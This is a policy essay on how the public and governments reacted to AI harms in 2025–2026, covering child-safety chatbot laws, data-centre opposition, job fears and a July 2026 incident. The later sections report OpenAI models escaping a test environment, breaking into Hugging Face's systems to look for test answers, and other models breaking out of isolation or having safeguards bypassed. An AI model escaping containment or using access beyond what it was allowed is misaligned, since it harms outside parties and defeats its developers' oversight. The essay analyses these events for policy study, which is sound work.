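Other evidence suggests that politicians can easily protect children without supporting wider AI regulation. In December 2025 President Trump ordered officials to draft a federal law that would override many state AI laws, but told them to leave child-safety laws alone. California did pass a law on frontier AI, SB 53, but Newsom signed it two weeks before SB 243, and it grew out of a separate argument about catastrophic risk. Social media is also a discouraging precedent for wider regulation. Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) reports that courts in New Mexico and California held companies liable for harm to minors in March 2026. The cases were still about minors, even though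 teenagers had been using these platforms for well over a decade.

The evidence these lawsuits uncover may do more for wider AI safety than the verdicts. If the court lets Iowa's claim proceed, the state's lawyers could demand OpenAI's internal records of how it tests agents. In *AI 2027*, the public learns about such matters only because an insider leaks a memo.

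## Opposition to data centres and to AI job losses

The chatbot laws followed particular deaths, but no one can name an event that turned Americans against data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) says data centres were practically a non-issue as late as 2025, yet in November 2026 voters in three states elected governors who wanted to pause their construction. Fear of losing work to AI has also grown without any one event to set it off, but it has led to far fewer rule changes.

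### How local complaints became a movement

*Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (Hatfield, 2026) reports that the United States had more than 3,000 working data centres in February 2026 and at least 1,500 more in development. A large data centre may need new power lines and a lot of water for cooling. Residents near proposed sites mostly worry about electricity bills, water, noise, property values and the loss of green space. One resident, quoted by Fortune (2026), complained that utility customers pay for grid improvements instead of the developer. Some of the organizing is older than the AI boom. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes a fight that Black environmental groups have waged for years.

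A data centre developer usually needs permission from local officials, so opponents can block a project by persuading one town council, much as campaigners against GM food had to persuade only a few supermarket chains. Residents of the next town can then copy what the first town's opponents did.

Most figures on the movement come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs. It tracks opposition groups, petitions, legislation and the projects that opponents have blocked or delayed.

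| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Value | Active opposition groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two years covered by its first report | – | $64 billion | At least 142 in 24 states |
| 2025 | – | $156 billion | 396 at the end of the year |
| January–March 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion | 833 in 49 states |
| April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | 843 in 49 states |

These totals are easy to misread, because a delayed project may still go ahead. In Data Center Watch's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, delayed projects made up $46 billion of the total and blocked projects only $18 billion. The totals also depend on judgements about whether opponents or another problem, such as a power shortage, held a project up. Data Center Watch sells the project-by-project data, so few outsiders can check those judgements.

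The value of affected projects fell by almost half in the second quarter of 2026, and the number of groups barely rose. But the 45 affected projects were still more than half of the large developments that Data Center Watch began tracking that quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

Some local governments now pause new data centres before any developer arrives. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists several that did so that summer. Harpersville, Alabama, stopped new data centres for six months after developers approached neighbouring towns. Santa Fe County, New Mexico, stopped them for 18 months, and Independence County, Arkansas, which was worried about its water supply, adopted a moratorium through 2031. Only Independence County's moratorium could pass the five-year test of durability.

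State politicians were slower to act. Legislators proposed statewide moratoria in 14 states in early 2026, and Maine came within one House vote of adopting one, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, later launched the first statewide moratorium, which covers new hyperscale (very large) data centres. In September the Republican governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing data centre permits.

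### The elections of 2025 and 2026

Electricity bills had already affected an election in Georgia in 2025, when Democrats won two of the five seats on the commission that regulates the state's utilities. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) recounts how Democrats won a third seat in November 2026 and took control of the commission for the first time since 1996.

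On 3 November 2026, communities in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, and opponents won 40 of them. Ohio had 21 of the measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that some Ohio cities banned data centres outright and others banned those using more than 25 megawatts. Voters in Piqua, where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, also removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed it. Other counts differ slightly, and a few votes were only advisory. Measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organized, so these results overstate opposition nationwide.

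US public opinion is fairly one-sided against local AI data centres. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports a Gallup poll from May in which about 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed. In NBC's exit poll, 76% of voters opposed one in their community.

Democrats who had taken hard-line positions on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Abbott after campaigning for a moratorium on data centres, although she had supported tax breaks for them in 2023.

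It is harder to show that the issue decided these races. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records favouring rapid AI adoption. But Republicans in Congress support data centres much more than Democrats do, so any election that went badly for Republicans would have removed many members with such records. Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't, perhaps because Republican candidates had turned against data centres too. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republican voters opposed a local data centre and still voted Republican.

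### Jobs

Fear of job losses is at least as widespread. In June 2026, 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and 5% expected more. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reports a steeper rise among adults under 30, from 61% to 73%. According to The Next Web (2026), 73% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public.

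The data on AI job losses are less clear than public fear suggests. The Next Web reports more than 96,000 job cuts in the technology industry during part of 2026, but a count of redundancies can't establish how many AI caused. In 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford used payroll records to show that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed work. In October 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale found no discernible disruption to the American labour market as a whole. Both findings can be true, because young workers in exposed occupations such as programming and customer service are a small part of the workforce. Both studies predate the far more capable agents of 2026.

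Policymakers have mostly responded to job losses by trying to collect information. In 2025, New York began asking employers whether automation had contributed to mass layoffs. That November, Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley proposed that large companies report AI-related job losses to the federal government. Workers have won some firmer limits through contracts. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, and their agreement prevents studios from requiring them to use AI.

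Workers have fewer opportunities to obstruct AI job losses than residents have to obstruct a nearby data centre. A developer has to apply for permits, and residents can attend the hearing, but an American employer seldom needs permission to cut staff.

### Concern and priority

General concern about AI barely changed while the campaign against data centres grew. Pew asks Americans whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the results for all adults, and the last row comes from Pew's analysis of young adults.

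| | August 2023 | August 2024 | June 2025 | June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More concerned than excited | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| More excited than concerned | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |
| Adults under 30 who are more concerned | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |

The large rise came earlier, from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023. But the share who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2024.

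Views of data centres changed much faster. Between January and August 2026, the share of Americans who thought data centres were mostly bad for the environment rose from 39% to 54%, and the share who thought they were mostly bad for nearby quality of life rose from 30% to 49%, according to Kennedy (2026), in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*. Scenario writers who followed only the general question about AI would have missed this backlash, the most effective in America that year.

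Voters can be concerned about data centres without considering them the top priority. In an NBC poll in October 2026, only 3% of voters named AI data centres as the country's most important issue. A few weeks later, 56% said in NBC's exit poll that AI and data centres had been a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). The two results don't conflict, because a voter can call several issues major but can name only one as the most important. Many voters also connect data centres with electricity prices, and would have chosen the cost of living in the first poll. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, AI itself becomes the top answer to the first poll's question after the leak.

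Americans are unusually worried about AI. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern is lower in many of 24 other countries that Pew surveyed. In South Korea, only 16% were more concerned than excited in 2025, compared with 50% in the United States. A scenario in which every public reacts as Americans do therefore needs a reason for South Koreans to react that way. In Europe, AI was a low priority even where people had doubts about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, and only 31% were confident that it would benefit humanity.

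### Would fewer data centres slow dangerous AI?

Opposition to data centres shows that a scenario can include limits on AI without a warning shot to trigger them. Opponents of a data centre can object to a specific site and its owner, so they never had to prove that AI had caused a disaster. Axios' *The 4 ways that AI could play out* suggests that "shut-it-down politics" could grow out of data centres or job losses alone.

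But companies could meet most of the opponents' demands without changing what they develop. A company could pay for its own power station, use less water and build further from houses, and still train the model it had planned. It could also build in another state or country. Restraint in one country could help its rivals. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Midterm Backlash Against AI Data Centers* (2026) mentions a report that the American election results could boost China's AI ambitions.

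The counter-argument is that AI developers need enormous computing power, and blocking data centres limits it whatever the voters' reasons. Goldman Sachs estimates that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned American capacity. One Texas site, planned at 6,400 megawatts, is meant mostly for Anthropic. Banks have also become more selective about which projects they fund, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Texas Blue Wave Could Stall AI Data Center* (2026).

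Suppose AI companies' total computing power would otherwise double every year, and restrictions left them with 45% less than planned at every date. By a rough calculation, they would reach each level of computing power log₂(1/0.55) ≈ 0.86 years late, or about ten months. The real delay would probably be shorter, because existing data centres would keep running, companies could build elsewhere, and no single office in Texas can stop every project. Still, even a few months would matter in a scenario as fast as *AI 2027*.

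Companies would also decide which work to cut back during the shortage. They use the same kinds of chips to serve customers and to train new models, so a company afraid of falling behind could raise prices or limit its free service to keep its most advanced training run on schedule. The public would then lose some useful AI while the most dangerous development continued.

Trippenbach and colleagues, who want the public to push for AI regulation, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. They found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, while existential risk had the least in every demographic group. They argue that people who mobilize over everyday harms will create demand for broader and stronger rules. The test can't show that this happens, since people who respond to a message about their jobs may want only to keep their jobs.

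Some politicians are already trying to join the two causes. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed both a moratorium on data centres and a ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *The AI twilight zone*. The moratorium has the support of hundreds of local groups and a record of winning votes. If an AI incident opens a policy window, Congress or a state might pass the moratorium because it was popular before the incident, as with the drug laws, even if halting construction did not address the problem with the model.

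## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026 and the response

The incident of July 2026 closely matched what people worried about AI safety had been predicting, unlike the complaints about data centres. Models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into another company's systems without being asked to. Within days, many people were calling this a warning shot, which had not happened on this scale with any earlier AI event. The response is less than five months old, but it is the first chance to follow a real AI incident along the six links from event to lasting policy.

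### What happened and when people found out

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. On 16 July it announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The company said it had reported the break-in to law enforcement, but it didn't know whose agent was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were behind the breach, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

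OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that it had been testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released widely that month, and a more capable model that it kept for internal research. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to find the limits of that ability, and had put the models in an environment meant to isolate them. The models got out and looked for the answers to the test, which they guessed Hugging Face might have. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July.

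The break-in did little damage. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* reports that Hugging Face found no changes to its public models and software. The agents opened only five customer datasets, apparently all connected with tests of hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that the break-in did not improve the agents' scores.

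OpenAI's security alerts did not flag the activity until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, and staff connected the two events the next day. On 28 July the company added that the models had also got into four accounts on other services. It published its full report on 26 August, alongside an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study dangerous AI behaviour. By then OpenAI had established that in late May one of its teams had seen an agent reach the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July had not understood what the May episode meant.

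The public might never have heard about the incident if the models had found their answers on one of OpenAI's own computers. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research's point that companies face more pressure to disclose incidents that harm outsiders. One OpenAI employee told *Time* that related incidents had been happening inside the company "for a while". An incident can therefore happen early enough to act on and still fail as a warning because only the developer knows about it.

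### Why earlier incidents passed by

The essay *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, written in early August, argues that little about the incident was new. It describes four earlier ones that Washington had mostly ignored:

- **GTG-1002, November 2025.** Anthropic reported that this Chinese state hacking group had used Claude to do 80–90% of the work in several successful attacks. The story made front pages.
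- **Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026.** Anthropic disclosed that this model had broken out of an isolated test environment and then posted on public web pages, which nobody had told it to do.
- **The Mexican government, December 2025 to February 2026.** An attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine agencies, including the tax and elections authorities, and stole hundreds of millions of records. Some concerned victims of domestic violence.
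- **JadePuffer, July 2026.** The security firm Sysdig described what may be the first ransomware operation (one that locks up data and demands payment) that AI carried out from start to finish.

The July incident may have drawn a different response partly because it made a better story, but how prominently an incident is reported evidently matters too. The Mythos break-out also resembled science fiction, but Anthropic had described it in a 244-page technical document that few people read.

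Hugging Face probably mattered most because it noticed the attack and published an account of it, which left OpenAI little room to stay silent. Having a named victim doesn't explain the response by itself. Mexico's tax authority, which was also attacked, is much better known than Hugging Face, and the people whose records the attacker stole had far more to fear. American officials may have cared more about Hugging Face because it is based in New York.

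The essay gives most weight to OpenAI's own emphasis on the incident. OpenAI called it unprecedented on the first day, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that it marked "an important moment for AI safety". No AI company drew the same attention to the Mexican case. This explanation is better, but Anthropic had also publicized GTG-1002, and the sense of urgency about that case was gone within a month. Congress discussed GTG-1002 at a hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing (*The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*).

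No person wanted the attack on Hugging Face, a clearer difference that the essay's comparison leaves out. GTG-1002 and the thief in Mexico were human attackers using a new tool, and officials already knew how to think about hackers. JadePuffer was also a criminal operation. Even Mythos, as Covino and colleagues point out, broke out because a simulated user had told it to, and it attacked nobody afterwards. They consider the July incident the first known case in which an AI acted outside its developer's intentions, chose a target and carried out a whole attack. Officials could blame only the models and the company that made them.

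Timing probably helped as well. Washington ignored Mythos's break-out but not its skill at hacking. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) describes how that skill alarmed national security officials and bank regulators. In early June, President Trump ordered a classified process for testing such skills and invited companies to give the government access to models 30 days before release. That week his administration also put export controls on Mythos and a related public model, Fable, after Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had to switch both models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls two weeks later.

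The officials who read about the Hugging Face incident in July had already spent three months worrying about AI and hacking. Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who also advised on the British scenarios, told Kahn and Forlini that the incident might not lead to regulation by itself, but American regulators had now had several wake-up moments. If this is right, the earlier events that seemed to have no effect may have made this one more effective. With only one success among five incidents, nobody can tell which of these conditions was necessary.

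### A warning, a blunder or an advertisement?

Some people never accepted that the incident was a warning about AI. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes the security expert Marcus Hutchins, who thought OpenAI's announcement was more public relations than admission. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) quotes the computer scientist John Thickstun, who pointed out that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Thickstun, its investors take stories about dangerous models to mean that the models are powerful.

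The marketing theory is hard to reconcile with the order of events. Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement before OpenAI said anything, so OpenAI didn't choose to have an incident to announce. The disclosure also led to state investigations, and Altman said in an interview that the company had paused training because of the incident. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that no company would invent an incident that made it stop training, but concedes that Altman might have presented a routine interruption as a safety measure.

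The sceptics have a stronger case about how both companies told the story. Hugging Face emphasized that American models had refused to help it investigate, because their safeguards misclassified its questions as an attack, and that a Chinese model anyone can download had helped instead. Hugging Face's business benefits when people use such open models. According to the blog, the Chinese model only analysed the records after the attackers had taken what they wanted, and it didn't identify the culprit. Some admirers nevertheless described an open model heroically fighting off OpenAI's.

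Other sceptics saw an ordinary security failure. Hutchins called OpenAI reckless for weakening the models' safeguards, containing them badly and not watching them closely enough to shut them down. Recorded Future, a security company, agrees that the oversight failure was the greater concern. Its analysts add that the models' methods were mostly familiar and most of their roughly 17,600 recorded actions achieved nothing.

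This criticism is fair, and OpenAI has accepted much of it, but it is compatible with the warning. OpenAI was careless, and its models used the opportunity to do something no earlier models were known to have done. Recorded Future itself gives the models its highest rating for autonomy because they chose and combined their own steps over several days.

The small amount of damage reassured some people, as Gwern predicted for near misses. The Astral Codex Ten post compares this to a patient who has been warned about cancer, develops a mild cough, and concludes that cancer isn't so bad. A first symptom is good evidence that the danger exists, but not of how bad it will get. This is true of the models' behaviour, and a single incident also can't establish how quickly that behaviour will get worse.

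**Attribution** to AI was about as strong as it could be, because both companies had detailed records. The blame went mainly to OpenAI. Klingebiel, a media researcher quoted by Straight Arrow, thought the phrase "going rogue" would excuse the company, but state officials still blamed it. The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and 14 others wrote that OpenAI had "unleashed" the model. If the problem is one careless company, the natural remedy is to make that company more careful, which doesn't require anyone else to slow down.

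That reading became harder to defend within three weeks. Anthropic searched its records and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into other organizations' systems, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *House Democrats demand OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs testify on AI hacking incidents*. The British government's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had interfered with real outside accounts and services during its tests, though the tests did not require this. Meta disclosed a case two days later. Anthropic's cases were less serious than OpenAI's, but several organizations had failed to keep models inside their tests.

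### Did the public notice?

Polls asked American adults whether AI was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace, and their answers hardly changed.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew | 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov | 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% |
| YouGov | 25–27 July | 63% | 24% | 2% |
| AP-NORC | Published 8 October | 64% | 27% | 8% |

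The two YouGov polls make the best comparison because the same pollster carried out both, and the second began four days after OpenAI's disclosure. YouGov (2026) also found 71% on a similar question in early May, so worry was if anything higher before the incident. Between the two polls in the table, the share fell from 66% to 56% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among independents, but these groups of a few hundred people are too small to support firm conclusions. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives the February figures.

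Many people may not have heard about the incident. In July and August, the research firm Engagious tested arguments for AI regulation on groups of conservative and liberal men and women. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that most participants had not heard of the Hugging Face incident before the session, and many were horrified when they learned of it.

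The firm first tried to persuade people that AI could be catastrophic by quoting warnings from Altman, Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In late July this worked fairly well on liberals but not on conservatives. For the August groups, the researchers replaced the quotations with a plain account of the incident, and both liberals and conservatives found an AI catastrophe plausible. The new script also acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may be why participants brought up films such as *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The size of the effect is uncertain because focus groups are small and the researchers changed other parts of the script too. The results still suggest that the incident could persuade people if somebody explained it to them, and that few people had heard it explained.

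Later polls found wide support for controlling AI. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and wanted to slow development without stopping it. Neither poll result has a comparable figure from before July, so we can't conclude from them that the incident changed anyone's mind. As with Sputnik, Washington and the industry reacted first and most strongly.

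### What officials did, and what had already begun

Several measures that look like responses to the incident began before it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported on 13 June that a group of states was investigating OpenAI. On 25 June, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to make companies report AI incidents. In Europe, the AI Act of 2024 had set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models.

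| | Before 21 July 2026 | Afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White House | Voluntary testing of new models, temporary export controls on two of them | A task force, but no binding rules on developers |
| Congress | Bill on reporting incidents | Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, three broader proposals |
| State attorneys general | Investigation of OpenAI on many topics | Joint letter from 15 states, subpoena from Alabama |
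| European Union | Law with a fixed date for enforcement | Questions to two companies, plans for formal investigations |

The first formal demands became public on 3 August. Andy Ogles, the Republican chairman of a House subcommittee on cybersecurity, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, asked OpenAI for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, 2026). Their letter was polite. In it, Ogles (2026) complained that models' safeguards can hinder people defending a network, which is an argument for better defences more than for restraint.

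The 15 attorneys general, all Republicans, were much harsher. They told OpenAI to preserve its records, leave whistleblowers alone and stop all tests of this type until it could show that it could run them safely. On 24 August the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) issued a subpoena under the state's consumer-protection law. Attorney General Steve Marshall called the incident an "AI lab leak", borrowing "lab leak" from the argument over the origin of COVID-19.

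On 10 August, 29 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI asking for the logs (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident*, 2026). Casar, a Texas Democrat, and his colleagues also asked the Speaker for public hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. OpenAI answered on 31 August without releasing the logs. Casar's office called the response insufficient, but as members of the minority party, the Democrats couldn't force the company to do more.

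President Trump's statements on AI were inconsistent. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax, according to the Associated Press. Three weeks later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported. In early November he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails if they left the United States competitive with China, according to Reuters. On 19 November Bloomberg quoted him telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". He had become less dismissive of the risk since September but still opposed binding rules. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI.

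**Other governments** also reacted to later disclosures. In June an OpenAI agent broke into a web portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident completely unacceptable, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). People were angry that the breach involved a scheme every Australian knows, and also that the government learned of it three months late.

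By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, perhaps that month. The incidents explain the Commission's choice of targets, but its powers came from a law that predates them, which allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026), some lawyers think that the law's research exemption covers tests of unreleased models, which could be an obstacle for the Commission.

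### Calls to slow down, and two pauses

The industry reacted more strongly than most scenarios assume. On 28 July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta signed it, as did five of Anthropic's seven co-founders.

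The letter appeared only a week after OpenAI's disclosure, but its organizers had probably started earlier, since collecting so many signatures must have taken time. It asks only for the means to slow AI down, not for an actual slowdown. Nate Soares thought it was too little, too late. But according to the Astral Codex Ten post, Kokotajlo became much more hopeful that governments would choose one of the better plans in *AI 2040: Plan A*, and raised his estimate of humanity's chances by a few percentage points.

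In September Amodei called directly for a slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported the call. In November Amodei proposed a law requiring outside testing, government evaluators inside the companies, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before companies could use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed this as "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to keep out smaller competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, since Amodei's company could afford to comply. But these leaders also had something to lose from a real delay, and the July incident had given them far more reason to ask for one.

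In August, OpenAI also announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for success. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August, partly because of the incident and partly because its next models were even better at hacking. Another research model then gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It now trains such models without live internet access.

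These pauses are the most direct restraint to have followed the incident, but they were short and voluntary, and the company that imposed them decided when they would end. The blog's argument against one company stopping alone is that its researchers and money would move to competitors, so the field might not slow down at all. This may exaggerate how fast people would move, but a two-week pause is too short to test the argument.

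The incident also affected disclosure. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October. Most dated from May or June, before anyone outside the company had asked. The stream of cases in the autumn therefore shows how much had gone unreported, and is not evidence that agents were getting worse. The Lemoine effect predicts that people grow bored with repeated alarms, yet the Medicare case, one of the later disclosures, provoked a stronger response from a head of government than the break-in at Hugging Face had.

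### Three proposals and no American law

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 already required developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents. Covino and colleagues think these laws probably didn't apply because the incident fell below their thresholds. A company whose model escapes its control and attacks someone else's servers could therefore have no duty under these laws to tell anyone.

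Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals to fill the gap at federal level, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones, and none would override stricter state laws. They differ in what else they require:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
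- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make companies get approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models harm outsiders without being told to, and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

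Approval before release would not alone have prevented the July incident, because OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible. Evaluators inside the company might have noticed the warning signs in May. The draft that best addresses the incident is therefore also the furthest from becoming law, and the President opposes strong regulation of any kind.

The government would also need people to do the work. CNAS reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the main federal office for evaluating advanced AI, gets about $10 million a year, while its British counterpart gets about $88 million.

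So far, the incident has led to demands for restraint, mostly from officials and people who work on AI, but no binding rule anywhere can be credited to it. It hasn't yet met the stricter definitions of a warning shot, which require most sceptics to change their minds or most policy-makers to want a halt. Bills that the US Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. A law passed later that year could not meet the five-year test of durability before 2032.

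## What the cases share and how to put a reaction into a scenario

Nobody can yet judge where the July incident will lead, but the older cases give some idea of what usually determines the outcome. In the table, a durable rule is one that has passed the five-year test.

| Case | Harm | Attribution | Proposal ready beforehand | Direction | Binding rule | Durable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
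| Elixir Sulfanilamide, US | 105 deaths | Clear within days | Yes, a stalled bill | Restraint | 1938 drug law | Yes |
| Thalidomide, US | 17 known American cases, thousands abroad | Clear | Yes, a stalled bill | Restraint | 1962 drug law | Yes |
| Three Mile Island, US | Almost none to health | Clear | No; a commission took six months | Restraint | Stricter plant rules | Yes |
| Chernobyl, Italy | Disaster abroad | Clear | Organized campaign | Restraint | Referendum, then closures | Yes |
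| Chernobyl, France | Disaster abroad | Clear | No party ready to use one | No change | None on reactor numbers | – |
| Fukushima, Germany | Disaster abroad | Clear | Yes, the phase-out agreed in 2000 | Restraint | Phase-out law | Yes |
| Fukushima, Japan | Three meltdowns | Clear | Local leaders had an informal veto | Restraint, partly reversed | Stricter standards | Standards yes, shutdown no |
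| GM food, Europe | None traced to an approved crop | No accident to attribute | Organized campaign | Restraint | Labelling and approval laws | Yes |
| Sputnik, US | None | Clear | Yes, failed education bills and rocket plans | Faster development | NASA and education laws | Yes |
| DeepSeek, US | Investors' losses | Clear | Yes, faster AI was already policy | Faster development, barriers to a rival | Device bans, a chip licence rule | Chip rule soon eased |
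| COVID-19 and pathogen research, US | Millions of deaths | Disputed | Partly, an earlier funding pause | Mostly defences, restraint later | Funding ban | Too early |
| Chatbot deaths, US | A small number of deaths | Strong, from chat logs | No; legislators wrote bills within months | Restraint of use by children | State laws | Too early |
| Data centres, US | Higher bills, noise, water use | No single event | Yes, bans that towns could copy | Restraint of building | Local bans and pauses | Too early |
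| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Little damage | Strong, blame on one company | A bill on reporting incidents | Demands for restraint | None yet | – |

### What goes with a lasting rule

The number of deaths is a poor guide to how strongly or quickly people respond. COVID-19 killed far more people than every other event in the table combined, but American rules on pathogen research took years to arrive. Three Mile Island and Sputnik did almost no direct harm, yet each led to a lasting institution within a year. Some harm, or a believable threat of it, probably helps people notice an event at all, but beyond that point more deaths did not lead to more law.

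Restraint came faster when an accident was clearly attributed to the technology, but clear attribution didn't guarantee it. The cause was as clear in France after Chernobyl as in Germany after Fukushima, yet only Germany changed its nuclear policy. The European rules on GM food have lasted even though there was no accident to attribute to it.

Whether a proposal already existed is a better guide. Proposals already existed for both drug laws, the German phase-out and the American education law of 1958. Three Mile Island and the chatbot deaths are exceptions, which suggests that a narrow rule, or one that a regulator can issue itself, needs less preparation than a new national law.

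It also mattered whether somebody with the power to act could gain by acting, or would lose little. Merkel was facing an election, and Italy and the British supermarkets gave up very little. Politicians adopt proposals that look useful to them, so a ready proposal and a willing politician tend to occur together, and 14 cases aren't enough to tell how much each contributed.

A rule's survival depended more on what it set up than on how alarmed people had been. The FDA and NASA had work to do every year after the news coverage stopped, whereas later politicians could easily reverse Sweden's distant deadline and Japan's local refusals.

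### The shocks that nobody remembers

The cases in the table are a biased sample because they are famous. People remember the elixir partly because Congress passed a bill in response. Few people today have heard of dinitrophenol, which also had victims but did not lead Congress to pass that bill.

A made-up example shows how large this bias could be. Suppose that 100 shocks occur and 10 of them lead to a law. Historians remember eight of those 10, but only nine of the other 90. Eight of the 17 remembered shocks led to a law, so anyone who studied only those would conclude that 47% of shocks lead to a law, when the true figure is 10%.

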